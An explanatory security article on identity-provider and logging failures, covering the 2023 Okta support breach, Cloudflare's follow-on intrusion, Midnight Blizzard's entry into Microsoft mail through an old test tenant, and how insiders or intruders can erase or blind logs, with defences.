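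The correction also leaves some routes to the key open. A week before Microsoft's disclosure, Mathew reported that his team had recovered an active signing key from the storage of a client's login server during an authorised test. They used the key to forge a token for a Global Administrator, and Microsoft's cloud accepted the token. Besides hardware protection, he suggests that companies stop using this kind of server.

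An organization that moves to a cloud identity provider no longer needs the server, but it still depends on a signing key. Researchers at the security company Semperis found that a similar forgery works against Microsoft's Entra ID and other cloud providers that let customers import signing keys made elsewhere, according to Dark Reading's *Echoes of SolarWinds in New 'Silver SAML' Attack Technique*. A customer can avoid this by letting the provider create the key and never release it. The customer then depends on how well the provider protects its keys and staff, and intruders have since stolen a key from Microsoft.

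## What did the 2023 Okta breach show about relying on one identity vendor?

Okta manages logins for more than 18,000 organisations. In autumn 2023 an intruder got into its help desk, where customers had uploaded files containing live session tokens, and used tokens from those files to take over login sessions at five of the organisations. The intruder did not steal a signing key or break into the service that logs people in.

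### From a saved password to a customer's tenant

Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, traced the breach to one service account that could read and update customers' support cases. Bradbury was Okta's chief security officer, so this is the company's own version of events. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved in that profile. Okta thought the intruder had most likely obtained them by compromising the employee's Google account or a personal device.

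From September 28 to October 17, 2023, an intruder could read Okta support files belonging to 134 customers. Some were HAR files, which record everything a browser exchanges with a website. Okta's support staff routinely ask for these files to help reproduce a customer's problem. The recordings can include the user's session token, and the intruder used tokens from them to take over sessions at five of the customers.

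The help desk had no authority over customers' tenants, but it held the sessions of people who did. Staff who report problems to an identity vendor tend to run their employer's login system, and Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) confirms that many users of the support system were Okta administrators. A review of who could operate, configure or grant rights over a customer's tenant would not have listed the service account, because its power over tenants came from what customers attached to their support cases.

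Strong login protection did not help either. BeyondTrust, a security company and one of the five, had secured its administrator's account with FIDO2, the standard behind hardware security keys (BeyondTrust, 2023). But the administrator had logged in before making the recording, so the token in it came from a session that was already authenticated.

Okta's first advisory, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, recommended that customers remove session tokens from recordings before sharing them. The files from BeyondTrust and the password manager company 1Password contained these tokens. Removing them would have protected a customer from this attack, but a support system that relies on every customer to do so will end up storing some live tokens.

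### Who noticed

1Password noticed the breach first. According to its *Security Incident report* (2023), a member of its IT team received an email on September 29 about a list of administrators that they had not requested. The intruder had also modified and activated a connection to a second identity provider, run by Google, which might have provided a way back in. 1Password removed the connection, and the intruder's attempt to use it on October 2 failed.

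1Password then tried to find out how the intruder had obtained the session. Okta's support log appeared to show that nobody had opened the recording before the attack, so 1Password suspected malware on the employee's laptop, although a scan found none. Okta relied on the same log and made the same mistake, suspecting malware or phishing at 1Password.

The log recorded the intruder's downloads, but Okta's investigators missed them for 14 days because they were searching the records linked to support cases. The intruder had opened the files from the system's general file list, which produced a different type of event with a different ID.

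BeyondTrust caught the intruder on October 2, within 30 minutes of its administrator uploading a recording. Its policy allowed access to the administrator console only from company-managed devices, so Okta blocked the intruder there. But the policy did not cover Okta's programming interface, which the intruder used to create an account with a name like those of BeyondTrust's service accounts. Alerts went off, and BeyondTrust disabled the new account before anyone used it.

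BeyondTrust warned Okta the same day, and on October 3 it asked Okta to escalate the case to its security team. Charlotte Wylie, Okta's deputy chief information security officer, told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that Okta at first did not believe the alert resulted from a breach of its own systems. On October 13 BeyondTrust gave Okta an internet address the intruder had used. Okta searched for that address, found the service account on October 16 and disabled it the next day.

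Some stolen tokens still worked after that. Okta's log was missing the intruder's final hours in the support system, so Okta did not find all the stolen files until October 19. On October 18, the internet company Cloudflare detected an intruder who was using a token from a support case. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) report in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the intruder had compromised two employee accounts and that Cloudflare noticed the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta notified it.

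Zaman and colleagues say the intruder had access to Okta's support systems until at least October 18, a day later than Okta says. Most likely, Okta had closed the service account but had not yet revoked tokens in files it didn't know were stolen. An unnamed customer had also reported suspicious activity on October 12, so at least four of the five customers noticed the intruder before Okta told them about it.

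### What the customers' checks had that Okta's did not

The customers could compare the records with what their own staff had done. 1Password's employee knew that they had not requested a report. BeyondTrust could see a session from an address in Malaysia, with no earlier login from there, and could ask its administrator about it. FireEye had caught the SolarWinds intruders similarly, by asking an employee about a new phone. Okta's investigators were dealing with a service account that had permission to read the support files it was reading, and they had no employee to ask about the activity.

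Customers could also see a stage of the attack where the intruder had to do something unusual. Reading a support file resembles ordinary work, but creating an account or changing an identity provider is rare in most companies, so alerts on these actions produce few false alarms.

These checks still depended on Okta. A request in Okta's service triggered the email to 1Password, and BeyondTrust based its alerts on Okta's log of events in its tenant. The checks worked because the intruder had entered Okta's help desk and not its production service, where an intruder might have been able to suppress them. 1Password noted that some of the intruder's lesser actions, such as viewing groups, had left no log entries. All three named customers also sell security products, and BeyondTrust used its report to promote one, so their success is weak evidence of how an ordinary customer would have done.

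### How much damage it did

Okta said in its defence that its production service was unaffected and that the intruder had accessed files from fewer than 1% of its customers. The published evidence supports both claims. The 134 customers whose files were accessed were about 0.7% of the total, and 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare all reported that the intruder did not reach their customers' data.

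On November 29, Okta announced that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used the affected support system. Okta's investigators had tried to recreate a report that the intruder ran on September 28, but their file was smaller than the one in their records. When they removed the report's filters, the sizes nearly matched. For 99.6% of the people listed, the only contact details were a name and an email address, but these are still useful to an intruder who wants to know which employees run a company's login system. Okta said 94% of its customers already required a second factor for administrators, which would leave roughly a thousand that did not.

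Customers in Okta's environments for high-security US government work were not on the list, because they used a separate support system that the intruder had not accessed. The support system for Auth0, another Okta product, was also unaffected. Keeping the support systems separate limited the damage, even though Okta ran all of them.

Okta's remedies included blocking personal Google profiles in Chrome on work laptops and offering customers a setting that makes administrators log in again if their network changes. The setting limits the use of a stolen token on another network, but at first customers had to turn it on themselves.

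### Four credentials that Cloudflare did not replace

Cloudflare stopped the October intruder but had to replace thousands of credentials exposed in the Okta breach. It missed one service token and three service accounts because staff mistakenly thought they were unused. An intruder began trying these credentials on November 14, according to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas.

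The intruder also tried to log in through Okta and failed. But they used the service token and one of the service accounts to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database, where they created an account that looked like a normal employee's. They used another service account to get into Cloudflare's source code system, where they viewed 120 of the 11,904 repositories and copied 76 of them to another Cloudflare server. Cloudflare could not confirm that the copies had left its network, but assumed they had.

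An automated alert revealed the intruder on November 23, two minutes after they added a service account to a group of administrators. Cloudflare disabled that account 35 minutes after the alert. It then replaced more than 5,000 credentials and examined 4,893 systems, and it reported no effect on customers' data. Okta told TechRadar, as reported in *Cloudflare hacked*, that it had advised customers on October 19 to replace credentials.

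This incident supports both sides of the argument about central login. The credentials leaked because Cloudflare depended on Okta, but the ones that still worked a month later were those that staff had to track and replace individually. If all four had really been unused, Cloudflare could have deleted them, and the intruder would have had no working credentials from the leak.

### When is central login worth the risk?

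A central identity provider lets a company enforce strong login and remove access in one place. Okta's *Threat Intelligence* (2026) advises companies to require online applications to support single sign-on and automatic removal of access. Okta profits from this advice, but the advice is sound for most applications.

Whether this outweighs the risk of concentration depends on what a company loses when one login fails. Suppose each of 20 applications with its own login has a 1% chance of being breached in a year, and a central login for all 20 has a 0.5% chance. Suppose also that four of the 20 are safeguards around one valuable system, and an intruder must get past all four to reach it.

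| | Separate logins | One central login |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one application | About 18% | 0.5% |
| Average number of applications lost per year | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chance of losing all four safeguards | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200 |

For ordinary applications, the harm from each breach mostly adds up, so the average number of applications breached is a reasonable measure of risk. Central login lowers that average whenever the central service is harder to breach than a typical application. A specialist vendor can easily meet that condition, since a typical application may have a weak password and no second factor.

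The important risk is losing all four safeguards together, and that is far more likely with central login, even though a central login is twice as hard to breach.

The numbers are invented, and the last row makes separate logins look better than they would be in practice, because employees reuse passwords and one administrator may be able to reset all four logins. Separate logins also lose some of the benefit of central control, since somebody has to remember to remove a departing employee from each safeguard. That is manageable with four safeguards, but Cloudflare's experience suggests it is much harder with thousands of credentials.

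A company could therefore use single sign-on for nearly everything and add an extra check, such as a hardware key that each safeguard verifies itself, for the few safeguards that must not fail together. Running its own identity provider would still leave a common point of failure. The SolarWinds intruders stole signing keys from victims that ran their own login servers.

### Phone calls in 2026

Intruders can exploit single sign-on without breaching the vendor by persuading an employee to log in for them. *Special Alert*, from the security company Silent Push, warned of a campaign that used phone calls and fake login pages to target more than 100 organisations. It described a hijacked session as a "skeleton key" to a company's applications. TechRadar's *Massive identity theft campaign targeting Okta single sign-on* found no confirmed breaches at the time among the companies listed as targets.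 Computer Weekly's *Wave of ShinyHunters vishing attacks spreading fast* reported on a related wave of calls and said the business data company Crunchbase had confirmed a theft of its data. Charles Carmakal of Google's security firm Mandiant told the magazine that the attacks did not result from a flaw in vendors' products.

In November 2026 a group calling itself Inception claimed AMD, Cigna Healthcare, Henry Schein, Paychex, PepsiCo, AutoZone and Lucid Motors as victims. These claims are unverified. Infobae's *Un grupo de extorsión llama por teléfono a empleados* (2026) reported that none of the companies had publicly confirmed an intrusion, and Okta could not establish whether the data the group published was authentic.

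A caller posing as support staff directs an employee to a fake copy of the employer's login page. The page captures the username and password, and the caller then gets the employee to enter a one-time code or approve a notification on their phone, which lets the intruder log in as the employee. Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site* (2026) reported that most of the fake pages imitated Okta, but that the one for Lucid Motors copied a different company's login system. The callers had evidently checked which identity provider each target used.

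Okta said the group's tools could not get past phishing-resistant login, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). This kind of login uses a hardware key or a passkey (a login secret stored on a device) that responds only to the website it was registered with, so an employee fooled by a fake page has no code to give away. Okta sells such a product, but the experience of one customer, Cloudflare, also supports the claim. Help Net Security's *1Password also affected by Okta Support System breach* noted that this kind of login had helped Cloudflare avoid a breach by phishers in 2022. Three Cloudflare employees fell for a fake Okta page in that attack, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

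Phishing-resistant login would not have stopped the 2023 breach, as BeyondTrust's experience shows, because the intruder stole sessions that were already open. Companies also have to set it up for each employee, and attackers have started to target that step. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) reported that another group had been using phone calls and fake pages since April to exploit passkey registration for Microsoft 365.

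Attackers can also exploit help desks. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the hackers who breached the casino companies Caesars and MGM in 2023 had persuaded employees to reset the second factor on Okta administrators' accounts. After its own breach, Okta recommended that help desks verify callers, for example by sight, before resetting the login of anyone with powerful access.

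## How did a forgotten test tenant open Microsoft's corporate email in 2024?

In November 2023 an intruder got into Cloudflare with credentials that its staff believed were unused. Late that month another group began breaking into Microsoft, also through old access that still worked. They guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant and found an old test application there that still had powerful access to Microsoft's corporate tenant. They used the application to give themselves access to employees' mailboxes.

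Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments identify it as the SVR, the Russian intelligence service that the US blamed for the SolarWinds operation. Microsoft's security team detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024. Microsoft said in a filing with US financial regulators that it had removed the intruders' access to the mailboxes on about January 13. It announced the breach on January 19.

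In that announcement, Microsoft (2024) said the intruders had accessed a "very small percentage" of its corporate email accounts, including accounts of its senior leadership team and of employees in cybersecurity, legal and other functions. They copied some emails and attached documents, and at first they seemed to be looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard itself.

### A chain of grants

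The intruders started with a password spray, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. They targeted a limited number of accounts and made few attempts, so that failed logins would not lock the accounts or set off alarms. They also routed their traffic through home internet connections to make the logins look as if they came from ordinary households. The account they got into did not have multifactor authentication.

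That account belonged to the test tenant, and its password did not give access to any corporate mailbox. The intruders needed a link between the two tenants and found one in a registered application.

A registered application is a kind of service account, and OAuth, an open standard, lets a user or administrator give it particular permissions. An application registered in one tenant can hold permissions in another if someone with enough authority in that tenant agrees. Whoever controls the application in its home tenant can then use those permissions.

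The old test application had what Microsoft called "elevated access to the Microsoft corporate environment". After taking it over, the intruders registered more applications of their own and created a user account to approve them in the corporate tenant. They then used the old application to give the new ones a role that lets a program open mailboxes in Microsoft's email service. Finally, they logged in through the new applications and collected the mail.

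| Step | Who had granted the power used | Safeguard that should have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to the test account | Whoever set up the account with only a password | A second factor, or alerts on password guessing |
| Take over the old test application | Whoever gave that account its rights in the test tenant | Alerts on changes to a disused application |
| Act in the corporate tenant | An administrator of the corporate tenant, at an unknown date | Regular review of what old applications may do |
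| Approve the new applications | The intruders, using the account they had created | Alerts on a new account approving unknown applications |
| Give the new applications access to mailboxes | The intruders, using the old application | Alerts on any grant of the mailbox role |
| Copy the mail | The intruders, through the role they had just granted | The log of mailbox access |

Microsoft has not named the people behind the first three grants, so those entries are inferred from how its identity service works. The third matters most because without it the intruders could not have moved beyond the test tenant. Somebody with authority over the corporate tenant must have approved the application's access, probably for a sensible reason such as testing a product against real systems. Microsoft has not said when this happened or why nobody withdrew the access afterwards.

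The log of mailbox access is the only safeguard known to have worked. Microsoft found the intruders by reviewing records of how programs had used its email service and drawing on what it already knew about the group's habits. By then they had been active for six or seven weeks. Microsoft now offers customers a detection rule for the fifth step, the grant of the mailbox role, but it has not said whether it had a similar alert at the time.

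Once the intruders had guessed the password, they worked with real accounts and real permissions. They did not need to forge tokens, unlike the group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which did so in 2023 with a stolen Microsoft signing key. Microsoft said that the attack "was not the result of a vulnerability in Microsoft products or services". That is probably right in a narrow sense, because the identity service enforced the permissions it had on record. The fault was that nobody had removed one of those permissions.

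### "Test" was only a label

Microsoft's staff described both the tenant and the application as test systems. Colleagues use such descriptions to judge what a system is for and how much care it deserves, but an identity system decides what an application may do by looking up its permissions. This application had permissions in the corporate tenant, so for access purposes it was part of that tenant.

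If the intruders had guessed the same password in a test tenant with no permissions elsewhere, they would have obtained some test data and perhaps a place to hide. The boundary between test and production therefore depended on the permissions that crossed it, and an organisation that wants to know where its own boundary is has to list them.

The old application was also easy to overlook because it could grant access to mailboxes but may not have had that access itself. Microsoft's account of the breach does not show that it held the mailbox role. A reviewer in October 2023 who listed only the programs that could open the executives' mail might therefore have missed it, but one who also listed the programs that could grant the mailbox role should have found it.

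The protections on the executives' own logins did not apply. A program with this kind of role logs in as itself, with no person present, and does not need the mailbox owner's password or second factor. An executive with a hardware key and a carefully managed laptop was therefore no better protected against this route than one with a weak password.

If 1,000 accounts can reach the mailboxes by some path and 999 of them use hardware keys, an intruder needs only the last one. The controls were therefore only as strong as the protection on the oldest, least watched account that could reach the corporate tenant without passing through them. The smallest disabling set for the protection of corporate email had one member, an account in a different tenant. This doesn't extend to everything Microsoft owned. In January, Microsoft had found no evidence that the intruders had reached customers' systems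 or its own production systems, and the old application's access may not have extended that far.

The weakest account was weak because it was old. Companies tend to apply new security rules to new systems first, so an old system keeps the settings it was built with. The people who understood it change jobs, and because nobody logs in, nobody notices anything odd. Even as its protection becomes outdated, an old account usually keeps its permissions until somebody removes them.

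Tenants are also easy to create. Microsoft warns customers that, without restrictions, a well-meaning employee can set up a new one. It recommends limiting this to people with a special role.

### Would current policy have stopped the intruders?

In its technical account of the attack, Microsoft said that if the same team deployed the tenant today, mandatory policy would ensure that it had multi-factor login and Microsoft's "active protections". This claim is fair for the first step, because a guessed password would not have been enough to log in. The intruders would have had to steal a session, trick someone into approving the login or look for another account.

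But the claim concerns new tenants, and this one already existed. Microsoft had strong login rules for its main systems in 2023, but they did not cover everything with access to those systems. Microsoft seems to have accepted this. In its first announcement, it promised to apply its current standards to its own old systems immediately, even where this would disrupt existing business.

Multi-factor login would also have left the other five steps unchanged. The old application could still have granted access to corporate mailboxes to anyone who took it over another way. Applications often log in with their own secret and have no second factor, so a thief who found the old application's secret in a file would not have needed the test account. Multi-factor login doesn't stop an intruder from taking over a session after its owner has completed the second factor, as the Okta intruder did.

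Removing the application's access to the corporate tenant would have blocked all of these routes. It would also have taken less work than protecting the test tenant well, provided that nobody still needed the application. But administrators have to know the permission exists before they can remove it. The corporate tenant is a better place to start looking than the test tenants, because its administrators can list every application with permissions there without first finding the forgotten tenants those applications came from. Microsoft advises customers to make such a list and to look hardest at privileges that belong to an identity that is unknown or no longer used.

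### The stolen mail contained other people's secrets

Microsoft closed the route to its mailboxes within about a day of detecting the intruders, but the intrusion continued. On March 8, 2024, Microsoft (2024) reported that Midnight Blizzard had been using information from the stolen mail to gain, or try to gain, further access. In the preceding weeks, the group had reached some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems. In January, Microsoft had said there was no evidence of access to source code. Both statements may have been true when Microsoft made them, since the later access came partly from information in the stolen mail.

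The intruders were also trying to use secrets they had found in the emails, including some that customers had shared with Microsoft. As Microsoft discovered these, it contacted the customers so they could protect themselves. It still had no evidence that the intruders had compromised the systems it hosts for customers. Some parts of the attack, such as password sprays, had grown as much as tenfold in volume between January and February.

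Emailing passwords and keys gives a mailbox authority over other systems that it isn't supposed to have. Okta's help desk gained similar power over customers' tenants when administrators uploaded recordings of their sessions.

US agencies were among the customers whose correspondence the intruders took. On April 2, 2024, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an emergency directive, *ED 24-02*, to federal agencies, and published it on April 11. *ED 24-02* described the theft as a "grave and unacceptable risk" to agencies and required those that knew or suspected that a credential had leaked to replace it immediately. By April 30, they also had to reset the credentials in associated applications, shut down any of those applications they no longer needed, and check the login records of the accounts concerned for signs of misuse. By the same date, every agency whose correspondence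 the intruders had taken had to work out what those emails contained and assess the damage.

The agencies needed Microsoft's help to carry this out. Microsoft and CISA told them whether the intruders had their correspondence, and Microsoft agreed to supply details of the emails that contained secrets. Without this information, an agency could still have replaced passwords, but it would have had trouble knowing which ones to replace.

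The directive covered only civilian agencies, although CISA (2024) warned that the theft might have affected other organisations. Arghire (2026) reported that CISA closed the directive in January 2026, along with nine others, including the one on SolarWinds, and said that the directive had achieved its objectives.

### What Microsoft has removed since

Microsoft had started the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, shortly before the breach. The programme's progress reports give some idea of how many leftovers like the test tenant there were.

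| Report | Unused tenants removed | Unused applications removed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 5.75 million | 730,000 |
| April 2025 | 6.3 million in total | No figure found |
| November 2025 | A further 560,000 | A further 83,000 |
| July 2026 | No total in the announcement | 1.4 million |

The first row comes from TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*, and the others come from Microsoft. If Microsoft counted no tenant twice, it had removed about 6.9 million tenants by November 2025. The application figure in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), which announced the July report, looks like a running total, though Microsoft did not describe it as one.

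These totals do not show how many of the removed tenants and applications had any access to the corporate tenant. If one in every million of the first 6.3 million tenants removed had such access, there would have been about six, and the 2024 intruders needed only one. Removing unused tenants in bulk makes sense because nobody has to identify the dangerous ones first.

A better measure of this weakness is what Microsoft calls cross-boundary credential isolation, which concerns credentials that would let an intruder move from one tenant or environment to another. Microsoft put this at about 94% in April 2025 and 98% that November, and the figure was 98.7% in July 2026. The remaining share therefore fell from about 6% to 1.3%. Microsoft has not published how many credentials the percentage covers, so outsiders can't tell whether 1.3% means a dozen or several thousand.

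Phishing-resistant login now covers 99.97% of user-device pairs at Microsoft. In a company with 500,000 such pairs, the remaining 0.03% would be 150. The percentage can include only accounts that the company knows about, and it reveals little about applications, which do not log in the way people do.

Other changes address the breach more directly. Microsoft has built a separate group of tenants for testing, development and demonstrations, with strict access controls. New tenants now go automatically into its security emergency response system, according to its April 2025 report, which should make them harder to forget. By November 2025 Microsoft had completed 78% of a programme to reduce the privileges of powerful applications, and had moved thousands of them to narrower permissions. It had also stopped using its own federation server in its employees' everyday work environment. The SolarWinds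 intruders stole keys from this kind of login server.

In the July announcement, Microsoft described its controls as reinforcing layers in which "identity feeds access governance, access governance feeds segmentation". Such controls usually do fit together this way, but this also makes the later layers depend on the earlier ones. If the permissions fed to the later layers are wrong, as they were for the test application, those layers will enforce the wrong permissions.

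### Applications that reach into other companies' tenants

Microsoft owned both tenants in this breach, but permissions can also cross from one company to another. Many small companies depend on this. They hire a managed service provider, a firm that runs other organisations' computer systems, and give its software access to their tenants.

In November 2026 the security company Todyl described an attacker exploiting such access (Jones, 2026, *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients*). The attacker used a stockpile of stolen application secrets, collected before November 1, to log in to Microsoft's cloud services as the applications. The attacker tried 45 registered applications at about 18 organisations, and at least 33 of the applications worked. Those logins gave access to 27 organisations, including the service providers' clients in energy, government, food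 and agriculture, transport and construction.

The attacker searched 25 tenants, downloaded 81 files and gained access to about 2,300 mailbox items. Todyl's researchers said the attempts were continuing. They believed a single person was running the campaign from one rented server and had automated most of the work. About 95% of the logins came from scripts, sometimes with 24 logins within 10 seconds. No human administrator logs in that fast, but a busy program might, so a company would need to know how each application normally behaves before using speed as a warning sign.

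The amount taken was small, and one security company's count soon after the campaign was discovered is likely to change. The campaign is still a clear example of authority crossing tenants. A client could have given every employee a hardware key and still lost its mail, because the provider's application did not need an employee to log in. The client's protection depended on how well another company had stored a secret, and the client could not inspect that storage.

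Microsoft lets a client's administrators limit the damage by restricting an application to the mailboxes it needs. A program that handles bookings for three meeting rooms, for example, can then open only those rooms' mailboxes. A thief could still use the application's secret, but he would get much less with it.

Microsoft has also begun to offer tenant governance tools for finding all of an organisation's tenants and managing them together. They include central policies and the delegation of authority from one tenant to another. These tools would help a company find a forgotten test tenant before an intruder does. But the delegation is itself a permission that crosses tenants, so an intruder who captured the central account could use it to reach every tenant that account manages. A company that adopts the tools should protect the central account at least as well as its most valuable tenant.

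## Can whoever controls a system also erase or blind its logs?

Microsoft detected the 2024 intruders through its log of mailbox access, and nothing it has published suggests that they could change that log. But administrators can often change logs, because in many organisations the account that runs a system also controls what the system records, how long it keeps the records and who may read them. An intruder who takes over that account can therefore steal data and remove the evidence.

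A log under such an administrator can fail in four ways:

- Nobody records the event, because the system does not log that kind of action or because somebody has exempted an account.
- Somebody switches recording off for a while.
- Somebody deletes the records, or shortens the time the system keeps them so that they expire before anyone looks.
- The records survive, but the only person who reads them is the person whose actions they describe.

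Deleting Tuesday's records leaves a hole where Tuesday should be, and switching a log off often creates an entry naming whoever did it. An event that the system never recorded leaves no hole, and a log that only its subject reads looks complete. (An honest reader can miss things too, as Okta's investigators did for 14 days.)

### The developer who changed the retention settings

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at a wireless equipment maker and had access to the credentials for its Amazon cloud and GitHub accounts. Prosecutors never named the company, but SecurityWeek identified it as Ubiquiti.

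According to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, an announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Sharp used his administrative access to download gigabytes of confidential data in December 2020, while he was interviewing for another job. He changed the company's log retention policies to hide what he had done. The announcement does not give the new settings, but they presumably made the records expire sooner.

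He also renamed his sessions to make colleagues appear responsible. None of the four failures covers this, because the record survives with a false name in it. Even a copy that nobody could alter would have contained the false name.

Sharp, who had stolen the data, then joined the team repairing the damage. While on that team, he sent the company an anonymous ransom note asking for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. The company refused, and he published some of the files. After the FBI searched his home in March 2021, he posed as a whistleblower and prompted news stories claiming that an unknown hacker had gained top-level access to the company's Amazon accounts. The company's shares fell by about 20%, losing more than $4 billion in market value.

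Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023 to damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. In May 2023 a federal judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay about $1.59 million in restitution. She rejected his claim that the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill", according to Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023).

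According to a news report carried by Vulners, investigators identified Sharp by tracing an internet connection to an account with Surfshark, a service that hides its users' internet addresses, and finding that he had bought the account through his own PayPal. His administrative access at work gave him no power over either company's records. Ubiquiti was partly lucky, though, because a more careful thief would have paid some other way.

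### The allegation at the National Labor Relations Board

The second case, which is still in dispute, involves the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that runs union elections and investigates unfair labour practices. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, one of the agency's IT staff, made a sworn declaration about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that January to make federal agencies more efficient. His lawyers sent the declaration to Congress with Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025).

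Berulis alleged that a manager who phoned him on March 3 had been told that the IT team should skip its usual procedure when creating accounts for DOGE staff and keep no logs or records of those accounts. The accounts were to be at "tenant owner" level, with almost unrestricted power to read, copy and alter data. Berulis said this was more access than the agency's chief information officer had.

This part of the declaration is second-hand, since Berulis was repeating what a manager told him about someone else's instructions, and it concerns records of the accounts' creation. NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) went further, reporting that DOGE staff had asked for their activities not to be logged. The declaration describes no such request, although it does warn that accounts this powerful can restrict, redirect or remove logs.

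Berulis says that on about March 5 he himself found a network monitoring tool switched off and a large block of records missing. He says he later found other alerting systems off, and that a scan revealed two powerful accounts whose origin his team did not know.

Some traces remained in other systems. Berulis saw about 10 gigabytes leave the agency's case management system, followed by a similar spike in traffic out of the network. The cloud bill rose 8% in a month but listed no new resources, which he thought could mean somebody had created expensive resources and quickly removed them. If he is right, the increase still appeared on the bill because a customer's administrator can delete a server but not the charge for running it.

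At least some of the records may be missing only because nobody ever set up the recording. Berulis acknowledged that the agency had no central system for collecting security events, and his network colleagues blamed missing or misconfigured tools when they could not analyse outgoing traffic. He did not claim to have reached a definitive conclusion, and he asked for an investigation.

Berulis said that a DOGE account had downloaded code, and Krebs on Security (2025) found that this code closely resembled a program a DOGE employee had published in January. The resemblance is circumstantial evidence, because anyone can download published code.

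### What the inquiries have established

When the allegation became public, an agency spokesman said the agency had not given DOGE access to its systems and DOGE had not asked for any. He said the agency had looked into Berulis's concerns and "determined that no breach of agency systems occurred" (NPR, 2025). The agency also told its staff it had had "no official contact" with DOGE personnel, according to NPR's *DOGE assigns staffers to work at agency*.

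The agency confirmed to FedScoop that its inspector general had opened an investigation (*National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach*). The investigation was still open in July 2026, according to a WIRED article that beSpacific reposted in part as *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026).

GAO, the congressional audit office, reported a narrower finding in *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026). Two DOGE staff joined the agency on April 16, 2025, two days after Berulis's disclosure, and asked for access to seven human resources systems. The agency approved two of the requests. GAO examined the sign-in log for the pair's main accounts and found no sign-ins up to July 25, when their assignment ended.

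GAO did not look at March, to avoid overlapping with the inspector general, so its report neither confirms nor refutes the allegation. GAO also could not verify how much access the agency had given the two staff, because the agency had deleted their accounts on the individual systems before GAO asked to see them. WIRED's article treats this as the removal of records showing what DOGE staff had done. GAO's wording supports a weaker claim, because GAO still had the sign-in log for the main accounts.

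| Question about March 2025 | Berulis | The agency | Independent inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were DOGE staff there? | Yes, from about March 3 | First contact was on April 15 | Inspector general's investigation, open in July 2026 |
| Did they get top-level accounts? | A manager told him they were to | It gave no access | Same |
| Did anyone suppress logs? | Monitoring was off and records were missing | It found no breach | Same |
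| Did they take data? | About 10 gigabytes left, contents unknown | It found no breach | Same |

A separate inspector general audit in August 2025 recommended that the agency review every privileged account once a year and meet federal requirements for recording events. The agency had done neither by the end of March 2026, according to the NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026). This fits Berulis's account of weak record-keeping and the innocent explanation for the gaps equally well.

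Sharp's false story about a hacker is a reason to test a whistleblower's claims before accepting them. Berulis, unlike Sharp, gave his name and swore to his account under penalty of perjury, but he could still be mistaken. A complete log from March 2025, held by someone neither side controlled, could have settled most of the questions in the table.

### A log account with its own administrators

The usual technical safeguard is to copy every event to a separate cloud account that holds only logs. Administrators of the monitored systems can add records to that account but cannot delete them, and administrators of the log account cannot control the monitored systems. The retention settings Sharp changed would not have affected this copy, as long as his credentials did not also give him access to the log account.

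This separation can fail if both groups log in through one identity provider, because its administrator can impersonate the log's custodians. The cloud provider's account hierarchy can also undermine it. Amazon lets a customer group many accounts into an organisation under one management account. By default, an account created inside the organisation has a role that lets the management account's administrators enter it with full rights. A company should remove that role from its log account, or at least set an alert for its use.

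The hierarchy can also protect the log. A customer can turn on Amazon's activity log for the whole organisation from the management account, and administrators of the other accounts then cannot switch it off. A developer with Sharp's kind of access to one account could still steal data, but he would need control of the management account to stop the recording.

### Storage that nobody can shorten

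Write-once storage prevents changes to a file until a set date. Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, has two modes. In governance mode, anyone with a special permission can override the lock, including an administrator who can grant himself that permission. In compliance mode, according to Amazon's documentation, not even the root user, the account's most powerful login, can delete a locked file or shorten its lock. Sharp's retention change would not affect files already locked this way.

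Amazon's documentation gives one exception, deleting the whole account. After closing an account, a customer has 90 days to ask Amazon to reopen it before Amazon deletes its contents. The management account can close other accounts in its organisation, so whoever captures it can close the log account and set in motion the deletion of logs that no one could delete directly. The defenders would have 90 days to notice the closure, which is ample if somebody uses the log account every week but much less safe if it is an archive that nobody opens.

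Microsoft's equivalent works differently, according to its documentation. A customer cannot delete a storage account while a locked policy protects files in it, but if the customer stops paying, Microsoft's usual data retention terms apply. In both clouds, the lock restricts the customer's administrators, but the provider can still delete the files.

The lock also has to last longer than an intrusion can go unnoticed. The SolarWinds intruders went undetected for almost nine months, so a six-month lock on the logs of their earliest activity would have expired before anyone noticed them. But a company that sets a very long lock by mistake must keep paying for the storage, and it cannot remove personal data that should never have been in the log.

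Write-once storage protects only the records that reach it. It does nothing about an exempt account or a monitoring tool in the off position.

### Alarms when a source falls silent

Each source can send the log account a small signal every few minutes, so that the account can detect a log that somebody has switched off and raise an alarm when the signal stops. Berulis says he came across the disabled network tool during his normal work. An alarm could have alerted the agency within minutes of the change, whether the cause was DOGE, a colleague or a fault.

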